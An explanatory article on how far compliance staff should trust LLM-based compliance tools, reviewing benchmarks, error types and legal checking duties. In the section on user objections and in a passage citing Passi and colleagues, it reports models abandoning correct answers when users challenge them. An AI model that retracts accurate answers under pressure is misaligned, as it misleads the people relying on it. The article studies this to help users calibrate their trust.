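# Calibrated trust in LLM-based compliance tools

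## What calibrated trust in a compliance tool means

A compliance tool is software built on a large language model that helps staff find, interpret, apply or document the rules their organisation must follow. Compliance officers, lawyers and auditors now use these tools in their daily work, but the tools make mistakes, so users have to decide how much to rely on them. A user's trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do on the task at hand. This idea predates language models and comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who worked with automatic controls. Parts of that research apply to generated text better than others.

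Staff use these tools for roughly four kinds of work. The first is answering regulatory questions, such as whether a rule applies to their firm and what it requires. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) sets a strict version of this task, in which the tool must find every article that governs the question and state what follows from each. The second is comparing an internal policy with a rule. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) tests this on 423 pairs of obligation and policy from one financial institution, each labelled compliant, partial gap or full gap. The other two are summarising due diligence files, which hold the background material a firm gathers on a customer or supplier, and drafting reports.

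Summarising seems to be the most common of these uses. It ranks first among the generative AI uses listed in *GenAI*, a chapter of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, though that ranking covers everything member firms do, not just compliance. In JD Supra's *Artificial Intelligence in the Compliance Function*, 88 percent of AI users in compliance and investigations used it to summarise documents. Regulatory reporting is less common. In Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), which a software vendor co-published, about a third of organisations used AI for it and two thirds expected to.

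### How a tool arrives at an answer

A language model writes by predicting what text should come next, a fragment of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Without other sources, it answers a regulatory question from what it retained of the rules, which may be imprecise or out of date. Many compliance tools therefore add a search step, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches documents such as a rulebook and the firm's own policies for passages that resemble the question. It gives the best matches to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. According to *CTRAG* (2026), this is attractive for compliance work because the answer can rest on source documents as well as what the model learned in training.

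The search can still miss the passage that matters. Rules depend on definitions, exceptions and cross-references, and *GraphCompliance* (2025) points out that similarity in meaning is not enough to collect all the evidence a regulatory judgment needs. The conditions on an obligation routinely appear elsewhere in the text, according to *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Suppose a firm of forty people asks whether it must file a certain annual report. The search finds the article that creates the duty but misses the exemption for small firms, which is in a definitions chapter and worded very differently from the question. The model then wrongly answers that the firm must file, and nothing in the answer reveals the mistake, because it quotes the article accurately and gives its number.

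A model can also make mistakes when it has the right passages, by misreading a condition or adding a requirement that no passage contains. Such content is usually called hallucination, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines as plausible output that is unfaithful to the source, policy, evidence or decision it ought to reflect. Correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent and confident, so the prose gives a reader very little basis for telling them apart.

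### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed work on trust by engineers, psychologists and organisational researchers, some of whom used the word to mean an expectation, others a willingness to act, and others the act itself. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means acting on the tool's output.

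A model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein links trust to reliance. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a compliance officer who believes that the tool found the right article the last few times comes to trust it to some degree, then intends to use its answer on a new outsourcing question, and finally pastes that answer into a memo. The chain can break at any link. An officer may trust the tool but not rely on it because the firm requires a second reader for every memo, or may rely on it despite distrusting it because there are forty questions to clear in an hour.

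Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the rules, bar opinions and training materials on AI in New York's courts and found that the documents imposing duties refer to verification and reliance but hardly ever to trust, as one would expect, since law regulates conduct. Trust still matters because nobody can check everything with equal care, and Lee and See argue that it guides reliance when a full understanding of the machine is impractical. An officer's trust in the tool affects which answers get a second look, long before anyone signs anything.

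### When trust fits the tool

Suppose a compliance team asks a tool 100 yes-or-no questions about whether particular duties apply to its firm, such as whether the firm must report a certain class of transaction or appoint an officer for that purpose. The tool gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and the team does not know which are which.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. A team member who expects about nine answers in ten to be right is well calibrated on these questions. A colleague who thinks the tool almost infallible overtrusts it, and one who thinks it no better than a coin toss distrusts it, in Lee and See's terms. Engineers also use "calibration" for the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, which is a separate matter. The level of someone's trust isn't enough to tell whether it is calibrated. In the Compliance Week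 and konaAI survey, 42 percent of respondents trusted the outputs of AI tools and 48 percent were neutral. Either group could be right, depending on which tools they had and what they used them for.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the team tries a rival product on the same 100 questions and it gets barely half of them right. If the staff trust it only slightly less than the better tool, the resolution of their trust is poor, because a large difference in capability has produced only a small difference in trust.

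Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular task and time. A user with high functional specificity trusts the tool to extract a filing deadline from a rule but not to compare a long policy with a directive, if it is good at the first task and poor at the second. A user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the tool's capability changes. If a regulator amends a rule and nobody updates the document collection, a tool that was reliable on Monday gives outdated answers on Tuesday, and this user becomes warier on that subject until someone fixes it. Williams describes how specificity fails in practice. A lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents, and found it good, starts using it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The tasks feel similar to her, but her experience with the first is weak evidence of how well the tool will do the second.

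The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells lawyers to fit their checking to the particular tool and task, and allows less checking where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams reads this as a demand for functional specificity. Following the advice requires knowing what the tool can do, but Williams argues that nobody has assembled the necessary evidence for legal work, which would have to cover how often tools fail, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. A single overall error rate would not be enough, because error rates vary from task to task. Williams also criticises organisations that run their own small tests, using different methods and keeping the results private. That criticism is fair as far as the profession's shared knowledge goes, but a compliance team that asks the same narrow kind of question every week can probably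 rely more on its own simple tally of the tool's errors than on a vendor's general claim.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. On the 100 questions, a team over-relies whenever it accepts one of the 10 wrong answers and under-relies whenever it rejects one of the 90 right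 ones. If a compliance tool repeatedly raised false alarms by reporting gaps in sound policies, staff would probably start ignoring it.

Writers on language models do not always distinguish trust, the attitude, from reliance, the act. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, adopts Lee and See's states but describes overtrust as excessive reliance. By that description, the officer with forty questions and an hour left overtrusts the tool, though the problem is a lack of time. Overtrust and lack of time need different remedies, since training on the tool's weaknesses will not help someone who already knows them.

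Calibrated trust also does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means accepting the right outputs and rejecting or correcting the wrong ones. The team member who expects nine right answers in ten still cannot tell which ten of 100 to reject. If she accepts them all, she over-relies ten times with perfectly calibrated trust. Whether that is unreasonable depends on how her reliance is judged. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes two views and credits the distinction to Fok and Weld. An outcome-graded view judges each acceptance by whether the output was right. A strategy-graded view asks whether the tool could be expected to do better than the user. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and a tool 99.999 percent, an unsure person does well to follow the tool, even though it will occasionally be wrong. This is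 less reassuring when the tool is right nine times in ten and a regulator is waiting for the result. But the user can also look the answer up instead of trusting either the tool or herself.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues divide what happens at this point into steps that existing studies often treat as one. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification means checking it against at least one other source, though a user can try this and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. Their review covers assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees, which includes an employer's own knowledge tool. However, most of the experiments it draws on involve shopping, medical questions or quizzes.

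A user can take any of these steps without the next. Suppose one of the 10 wrong answers is a "no" when the duty does apply. One officer thinks it sounds odd but uses it anyway because the memo is due at noon. Another opens the article the tool cites and finds that it reads much as the tool described, but misses the provision two chapters later that makes the duty apply to the firm. This officer has checked the answer without finding the error, and may now be more confident in it. A third doesn't trust the tool and calls outside counsel instead, rejecting the wrong answer without having found an error in it. An officer may also check an answer without doubting it, if the firm requires checks on every output.

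Experiments have found some of the same gaps. Blanchard and colleagues review one in which discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of it in general but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. In another experiment, researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a model's replies to 77 people. One habit that distinguished those who over-relied more heavily on the model was accepting a falsehood despite hesitating over it. Neither study involved compliance staff, who have professional reasons to be more careful. Still, a firm that has taught its staff to be wary of hallucinations should not assume that they now catch them.

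Verifying a tool's answer requires a source other than the tool itself, so asking it whether it is sure does not count. Passi and colleagues (2024) noted that models often apologised and abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. A retraction made under such a challenge is no better evidence than the original answer.

### Errors in the text and errors missing from it

How much checking can achieve depends on the kind of error. Williams separates errors of commission, which are present in the output, from errors of omission, which are not. An invented citation, a misquoted source and a misstated court ruling are all errors of commission, and a reader can test each against the record. An omission might be a controlling authority that the tool failed to find or a material fact left out of a summary. Nothing on the page points to it. (Human-factors researchers sometimes use "error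 of commission" for the user's act of following bad advice, which is something else again.)

Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do, so reviewing the output cannot, even in principle, discharge the duty to check. That seems right for open-ended legal research but a little too strong for some compliance work. An experienced officer reading a summary of a supplier's file will notice if it doesn't mention ownership, because she knows what such a summary ought to contain. And when a team compares a policy with a rule, it can list the rule's obligations beforehand and check whether the tool has dealt with each one. But somebody has to make that list, and if the tool makes it, the tool can leave out an obligation at that stage.

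An omission can also make a statement false. The tool left out an exemption, so its statement that the firm of forty people must file was wrong. A reviewer who checks the quotation will still find it accurate.

### What changes when the output is text

Lee and See treated reliance on automation as a choice between engaging the machine and disengaging it, as with an autopilot. They knew that reliance is often a matter of degree, but the simplification made the discussion manageable. It doesn't work for generated text, where a two-page comparison of a policy with a rule may contain thirty separate claims, most of them right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe that the "unit of reliance" varies. A user may accept the general direction of an answer but question particular facts in it, or keep one sentence and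 discard the next. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a compliance officer relied on the document as a whole, because she relied on only some of its claims, which may or may not have been the sound ones.

Users can usually examine text before anything happens, which is an advantage over the autopilot. Williams makes this point about lawyers, who therefore need trust less than pilots do. But this helps only if users examine the text carefully, and long, polished text discourages that. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat an output's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, partly because there is so much to check. Ibrahim and colleagues add that citations, structured layout and an assertive tone make text resemble an expert's work and give it an expert's authority. Competent compliance writing has all of these features too, so readers cannot simply learn to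 distrust them.

The 100 questions leave this complication out, since each answer is a yes or no that the team can accept or reject whole. Much of the experimental work also uses two-way answers. The few studies of reliance on language models that Ibrahim and colleagues found mostly had people judge factual statements true or false. In a real office, the model would give a paragraph of reasons with its "no", and an officer might find the reasons persuasive and still decide that the duty applies. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who does that has relied on the model, but leave the question open.

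## How reliable compliance tools are on different tasks

Users can calibrate their trust in a compliance tool only if they know how reliable it is. In published tests of compliance work, measured reliability ranges from under 40 percent to nearly 90 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tasks, the material given to the model and the marking method, so a compliance team needs to know these details before it can use a score.

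### Everyday compliance tasks

The broadest test comes from EQS Group, a Munich company that sells compliance software, and the BCM, a German association of in-house compliance officers. It has 120 tasks in ten areas, including risk assessment, policy development and investigations. Some tasks have one right answer, while others require a written answer that a human jury marks.

EQS Group's *AI in Compliance moves from hype to results* (2025) reports the first round, which compared six models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.5. The models did best on structured work, averaging 91.8 percent when they matched one set of data to another and 90.8 percent when they applied given rules to a described situation. Scores varied much more on data analysis, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88 percent, GPT-5 62 and the older GPT-4o 28. On open-ended writing, such as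 a report on an internal investigation, GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.4 percent.

EQS Group's *EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* (2026) tests four newer models on the same tasks as the first round. GPT-5.4 leads with 87.6 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 87.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 86.1. The top overall score rose by less than one point, but scores on open-ended work rose for every vendor, by as much as 17 or 18 points, and EQS now considers such drafts usable after a light review. A team that mainly drafts reports would have missed the change that mattered to it if it had followed only the top overall score.

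EQS Group profits if compliance departments decide that AI is ready for their work, so an independent repeat of its test would be valuable. In the first round, EQS found only three clear hallucinations, a rate it gives as 0.71 percent, and it links this result to tasks that were clearly defined and came with context. A model given the relevant policy seldom needs to recall a rule from memory, so staff who type a question into a chat window without any context should expect more hallucinations.

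### Questions about one law

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested a narrower task in more detail. They wrote 110 open-ended questions about the EU AI Act for a challenge that the German company regenold ran and paid for. Each question has a checklist of up to five points that a correct answer must contain, and most also list articles the answer should cite. For example, an answer on when a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must cover four points, one of which is the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

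The company approached about 50 organisations, and five entered purpose-built assistants. The researchers compared these with three off-the-shelf systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval step that fetched five excerpts, and an unnamed model with built-in search. The table shows how often each system got every point on the checklist right, first when the user simply asked and then after the user objected to the answer. The last column shows the share of expected references that each system cited to the right paragraph when the user simply asked.

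| System | Fully correct (%) | Fully correct after objection (%) | Expected references cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (purpose-built) | 90.3 | 87.0 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| Pharos Labs (purpose-built) | 89.1 | 86.4 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| Antifragile AI (purpose-built) | 81.2 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Anonymous company (purpose-built) | 80.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 |
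| Unnamed model with built-in search | 70.9 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Anonymous university lab (purpose-built) | 62.7 | 61.8 | 66.0 |

Pharos Labs won the challenge and Ansvar AI came second, but neither was clearly more correct than GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval. The ranking was based on an overall score that combines eight measures, including brevity, tone and speed. Pharos Labs was particularly good at leaving out references that the question did not call for, so an officer who checks its answers has fewer articles to open. When the user simply asked a question, the other three purpose-built assistants gave fewer fully correct answers than either version of GPT-5.5.

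Citation quality and answer quality were only weakly correlated across individual responses (0.18), so an answer that cites the right article may still be wrong about what follows from it. The systems also found the right article more often than the right paragraph. On a question about AI systems that interact directly with people, all eight tested systems left out at least one expected reference, both before and after the objection.

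GPT-5.4, a language model, marked the answers. A human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions, about half of them chosen because the model had failed the answer or given different verdicts on repeated markings, and agreed with all 50. For two of them, though, agreement depended on which of the model's differing verdicts was used, so the total could have been 48. The agreement is good evidence that the model applied the checklists properly, but weaker evidence that the checklists themselves were adequate. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could meet every point and still contain an undetected invented claim.

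Some checklists are also debatable. The point that systems missed most often came from a question about software that only structures information or removes duplicates, in an area the Act lists as high-risk. The checklist requires a clear "no" to whether such software is high-risk, and the marker failed "not necessarily". The researchers concede that this may partly reflect the question-writer's preference. "Not necessarily" may even be the better answer, because the exception for narrow tasks does not cover systems that profile people, as a scripted answer elsewhere in the test correctly explains. Other failures were plain omissions, such as when most systems were asked when a provider may process sensitive personal data to correct bias and did not mention compliance with data protection law.

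### Where specialised tools have an edge

Specialised models did much better than general ones at labelling documents in one study. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop (2025) had models label 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules with the obligations they contain, choosing from 164 labels. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a system finds most of the labels that apply and adds few that don't. A small model trained for the task scored 0.58, against 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model, and 0.31 for GPT-5. When the models had only 19 broad categories to choose from, the small model's score rose to 0.79 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.69.

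Ashton-Lelliott works for RegGenome, the company that makes the specialised model, so the comparison is not neutral. But the result is plausible and need not conflict with the regenold challenge. The specialised model was trained on pages that experts had labelled, while the general models had only the instructions in the prompt. This training probably helps most when a firm wants a tool to follow a particular classification scheme. For questions about a public law, a strong general model that is given the text may already be as good as a specialised one.

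### When the user objects

Passi and colleagues had noted that models often gave up correct answers when users challenged them, and the regenold challenge included a "hard mode" to test for this. Each question came at the end of a long scripted conversation about the AI Act. After the assistant answered, a scripted user said the answer seemed wrong and might contain hallucinations, then asked again, and only the second answer counted.

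The losses were small. GPT-5.5 with retrieval lost 0.3 points, the two winners about 3 each, and GPT-5.5 with web search a little over 4. Two weaker systems improved by about 5 points. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that when the first answer was poor, the objection prompted a better one.

These are net figures, however. Ansvar AI's fall of 3.3 points amounts to about four questions, which could mean that four right answers became wrong, or that ten did while six wrong ones became right. The net figure therefore doesn't show how often a challenge turned a right answer wrong, which is what matters to an officer who challenges a correct answer. The scripted user's message also put rather weak pressure on the tool, since it never argued for a particular wrong answer. A manager who insists, with reasons, that a reporting duty doesn't apply puts a different kind of pressure on it.

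### Why scores run from under 40 percent to nearly 90

The lowest scores come from *Swiss-Bench SBP-002* (Uenal, 2026), which tested ten models on 395 questions about Swiss law and regulation in March 2026. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, got 38.2 percent right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with 35.4 percent. Several differences between this test and the others partly explain the low scores.

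The mix of tasks in a test is one factor that affects how reliable compliance tools appear. Averaged over the ten models, 72 percent of legal translations were correct, as were 69 percent of case analyses, which asked for a decision such as approve or dismiss. The models averaged 7.5 percent on direct questions about regulations and 6.4 percent on finding gaps between a firm's practice and the rules. On a test of only translation and case analysis, the same models would have averaged around 70 percent.

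Retrieval probably matters even more. Uenal gave the models no documents or search, so they had to answer from their training. They averaged 44 percent on Swiss federal law but only 8 percent on financial market rules, probably, Uenal suggests, because the specialised circulars are scarce in training data. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found more directly that models given the text of the relevant statutes consistently made fewer false references than models without it. In the same study, 14.8 percent of references to statutes were false, compared with 66.9 percent of references to precedents. A Swiss bank whose tool searches the regulator's circulars could reasonably hope for much better than 8 percent, but it would have to test that for itself.

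Strict marking also lowers the Swiss scores. Legal accuracy counts for 50 percent of each mark, citations for 30 percent and completeness for 20 percent, and an answer needs at least 0.8 to count as correct. An answer with no legal errors but only half marks for citations and completeness gets 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.75, which counts as partially correct. Even if every partially correct answer counted as correct, the best model would score only 52.6 percent.

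In other tests, the choice of what to count makes a bigger difference. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as failed if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. When their best system answered questions about European data protection law, an average of 1.5 percent of the claims in each answer failed. But each answer made about 18 claims, and 20 percent of answers contained at least one failed claim. The second figure is more relevant to someone who wants to paste a whole answer into a memo. The regenold results show a similar effect. Systems failed hard questions nearly twice as often as easy ones, but the hard questions had about twice as many points to get right. Once the researchers accounted for the number of points, the link with difficulty was no longer statistically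 significant.

Uenal draws no conclusion from the Swiss test about how well the models handle each language, because the mix of questions differed between languages. Models scored 32 percent in Italian and 19 percent in German, but 31 percent of the Italian questions were translation or case analysis, the two easiest kinds, compared with 7 percent of the German ones. A firm that works in several languages would need to compare results on the same questions in each.

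The last difference is who grades the answers. A panel of three models graded the Swiss answers, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also took the test, scoring 16.5 and 26.1 percent. Uenal had a Swiss-trained lawyer review 100 of the reference answers. The lawyer found no legal errors but rated only 73 fully correct, mostly because the rest lacked page references or did not distinguish Swiss from German law clearly enough. Nobody has compared the panel's grades with a human expert's.

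### Judging whether a document complies

Human experts don't always agree on the right answer, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a tool's reliability. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, each relevant to one article of the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten models then rated the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article supplied.

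Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the middle human rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. In the Swiss test, models averaged only 6.4 percent on gap analysis, a roughly similar task of judging whether what a firm does satisfies a rule. But the models rating the excerpts were given the rule, and their ratings only had to be close to the human one on a five-point scale. A one-point difference can still matter in practice, for instance if it separates a doubtful case from one that a team would approve.

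The human ratings agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three raters gave one excerpt about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5, so a tool that disagrees with a single expert on such a case is not necessarily wrong.

Some models' ratings were also skewed in one direction. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the median human rating on 54 percent of excerpts and lower on less than 2 percent. In a policy review, a model this lenient would miss real compliance gaps. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its agreement with the experts worsened on every other measure.

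### Legal research tools

The older evidence on commercial tools comes from legal research. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The study compared them with GPT-4 as a general-purpose model, so the figures are from an earlier generation of models.

A newer paper, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested a different feature from the same two companies, their tools for comparing laws across states. The results were not encouraging: on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. Answering "yes" every time would have got 50 percent. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave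 the other systems.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83 percent. When the researchers checked its apparent errors, they found that many came from gaps in the answer key, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92 percent. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so comparing STARA's 92 percent with their 58 and 64 percent would be unfair.

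Das and colleagues provide more recent evidence on hallucination, although they studied research systems, not commercial products. They tested all eight combinations of two search methods and four models on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The rate depended on the search method as well as the model. On data protection questions, GPT-5 produced such answers 20 percent of the time with one method and 36 percent with the other. A vendor who discloses only the model therefore leaves out important information about how often a product may hallucinate.

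People make mistakes in legal research too, and in one test AI products scored higher than lawyers (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). The test compared three legal products and ChatGPT with a human baseline on 200 questions about American law (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so their customers can learn little from the result about the products they use.

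### Why one average cannot guide reliance

The two commercial tools in the state law test had similar accuracy, at 58 and 64 percent, but these figures don't show that they made opposite kinds of mistake. Westlaw AI found 91 percent of the provisions that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI was right 69 percent of the time when it said "yes", but it found only 29 percent of the provisions. Westlaw AI users should therefore check the laws it reports, while Lexis+ AI users should mainly worry about the laws it omits, which are far harder to check.

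An average can also hide variation from one run to the next. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop ran each model five times on the same pages with the same settings. GPT-5's score on a given label changed by about 6 points on average between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed. But on the multiple-choice tasks in the first EQS round, most models gave the same answer more than 95 percent of the time. Stability on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee stability on another, and a team that tries a question once sees only one of the answers it might get.

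A team also can't assume that a newer model is better at everything. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its legal citations, a higher rate than the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives a reader more to check. The newest model named in any of these compliance tests is GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher, but no one has yet published their results on these benchmarks.

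Trust in a compliance tool needs to be specific to the task. GPT-5 averaged 86.5 percent in the first EQS round but scored 62 percent on data analysis and 67.4 percent on open-ended writing. An officer who expected the average score on every task would have trusted it too much on both.

### How errors build up over several steps

Many compliance processes have several steps, and an error in any one of them makes the outcome wrong. In its second round of tests, EQS Group simulated the handling of a conflict of interest, such as an employee disclosing a stake in a supplier. The model had to classify the disclosure, assess the risk, route it to a reviewer and propose ways to reduce the risk. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on each step. EQS tested the steps separately rather than as a connected workflow, but it takes the results as a sign that such workflows are becoming feasible.

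Suppose a disclosure goes through four steps, each of which is right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. Of 100 disclosures, 90 are still correct after the first step, 81 after the second, about 73 after the third and about 66 after the fourth. In general, if each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*. For 90 of the 100 disclosures to come out right, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97.4 percent of the time.

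Errors in a real process are unlikely to be fully independent, because a confusingly written disclosure may cause trouble at every step. Suppose each of four steps fails on ten of 100 disclosures. If all four fail on the same ten, 90 disclosures still come out right, but if each fails on a different ten, only 60 do. Without a test of the connected process, 90 percent at each step is consistent with anything from 60 to 90 percent overall. Even that range assumes that the later steps do as well on the model's earlier output as on the test material. It also assumes that a score of 90 percent means 90 correct cases out of 100, which may not hold where markers give partial credit.

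The steps are also unlikely to be equally reliable. Radical Compliance's *Study Ranks AI Models on Compliance Tasks* reports that the first EQS round divided the same process into five steps. Models were perfect at rule-based steps, such as choosing a category for the disclosure, but did much worse when they had to work out what further information would show whether the disclosure posed a corruption risk. The whole process can be no more reliable than its weakest step, so if one step is right 60 percent of the time, at most 60 disclosures in 100 will come out right.

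Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop give a three-step example in which a system finds relevant pages, extracts the obligation and labels it. They report that the specialised model gets 18 more documents in 100 through all three steps than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 64 percent, which implies totals of roughly 46 and 28. Those totals are close to the product of the F1 scores for the first and last steps. F1 is not the share of documents a system handles correctly, so the totals are best read as an illustration of how quickly moderate scores shrink across chained steps.

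## When to accept, check or escalate an output

The user of a tool that gets nine answers in ten right has to decide whether to accept each answer, check it first, or pass it to someone who knows the subject better. Professional and regulatory rules restrict that choice, but most do not specify how much checking is needed. A simple calculation can help the user decide, provided she can put rough numbers on the tool's errors and on her own ability to catch them.

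### What lawyers must check

Lawyers have the most explicit rules. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who wants a tool to summarise a large set of long contracts may first test it on a smaller subset. If those summaries are accurate, she may not need to review the whole set by hand.

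National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that past experience is a weak reason to check less, because vendors keep changing their tools. It also criticises the contracts example for ignoring the stakes of the matter and whether the subset resembles the rest of the contracts. It accepts subset testing for a first pass if the test is recent and uses the same tool, workflow and documents as the real job.

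The size of the subset also matters. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the tool may still be fairly unreliable, because a tool that gets 14 percent of summaries wrong would pass that test about one time in twenty. If the lawyer checks 60 summaries, a tool with the same chance of passing would get only about 5 percent wrong.

New York's courts adopted a rule on AI, Part 161, effective June 1, 2026. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) lets lawyers and parties use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. An appendix contains a stricter model rule, which each court may adopt or ignore. Where a court adopts it, anyone who used AI must review the paper carefully and make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did so. A notice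 to lawyers, the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), presents this duty as if it applied in every court, although the order leaves that choice to each court. The difference matters less than it may seem, because a signature on any New York court paper already certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous argument.

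The model rule's certificate covers errors in what a paper says, but not omissions. A brief that cites only real cases but misses the controlling one could satisfy it, although the lawyer may still have breached other professional duties. Part 161 also applies only to papers for a court, so a compliance memo on the same question falls outside it.

In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing invented cases. Williams cites a database that now lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* describes New York's *Ader* case, in which a lawyer conceded using AI and said he had verified the results but must have missed some errors. Judge Cohen did not accept reliance on the research of others, including AI, as an excuse. Judges can also miss fabricated material. *Why Avoid Generative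 Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotes and a reference to a case that apparently never existed.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that such penalties keep lawyers checking, because the consequences of skipping a check now outweigh the effort of doing it. This is a plausible account of their incentives, but the number of entries in the database shows that many lawyers still check badly or not at all. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings comes from these lawyers.

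### What regulators ask of compliance departments

Compliance staff who never file court papers face looser expectations. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, as revised in September 2024, lists questions for prosecutors judging whether a company's compliance program works. Among the several about AI, prosecutors may ask whether the company has controls to ensure that the technology is reliable, and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess the AI. The second question is useful because a tool that gets one answer in ten wrong could be better or worse than the officer whose work it replaces.

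FINRA reminded brokerage firms in its Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules are technology-neutral, so they apply to work done with generative AI just as they do to any other work. A firm that uses generative AI to supervise its staff, for instance to review their emails, should have policies on the model's reliability and accuracy. In these documents, neither the Justice Department nor FINRA sets an acceptable error rate or a share of outputs to check.

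### Which tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets stronger oversight duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override an output and to stay aware that they may over-rely on it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act leaves deployers to decide how much those people should check.

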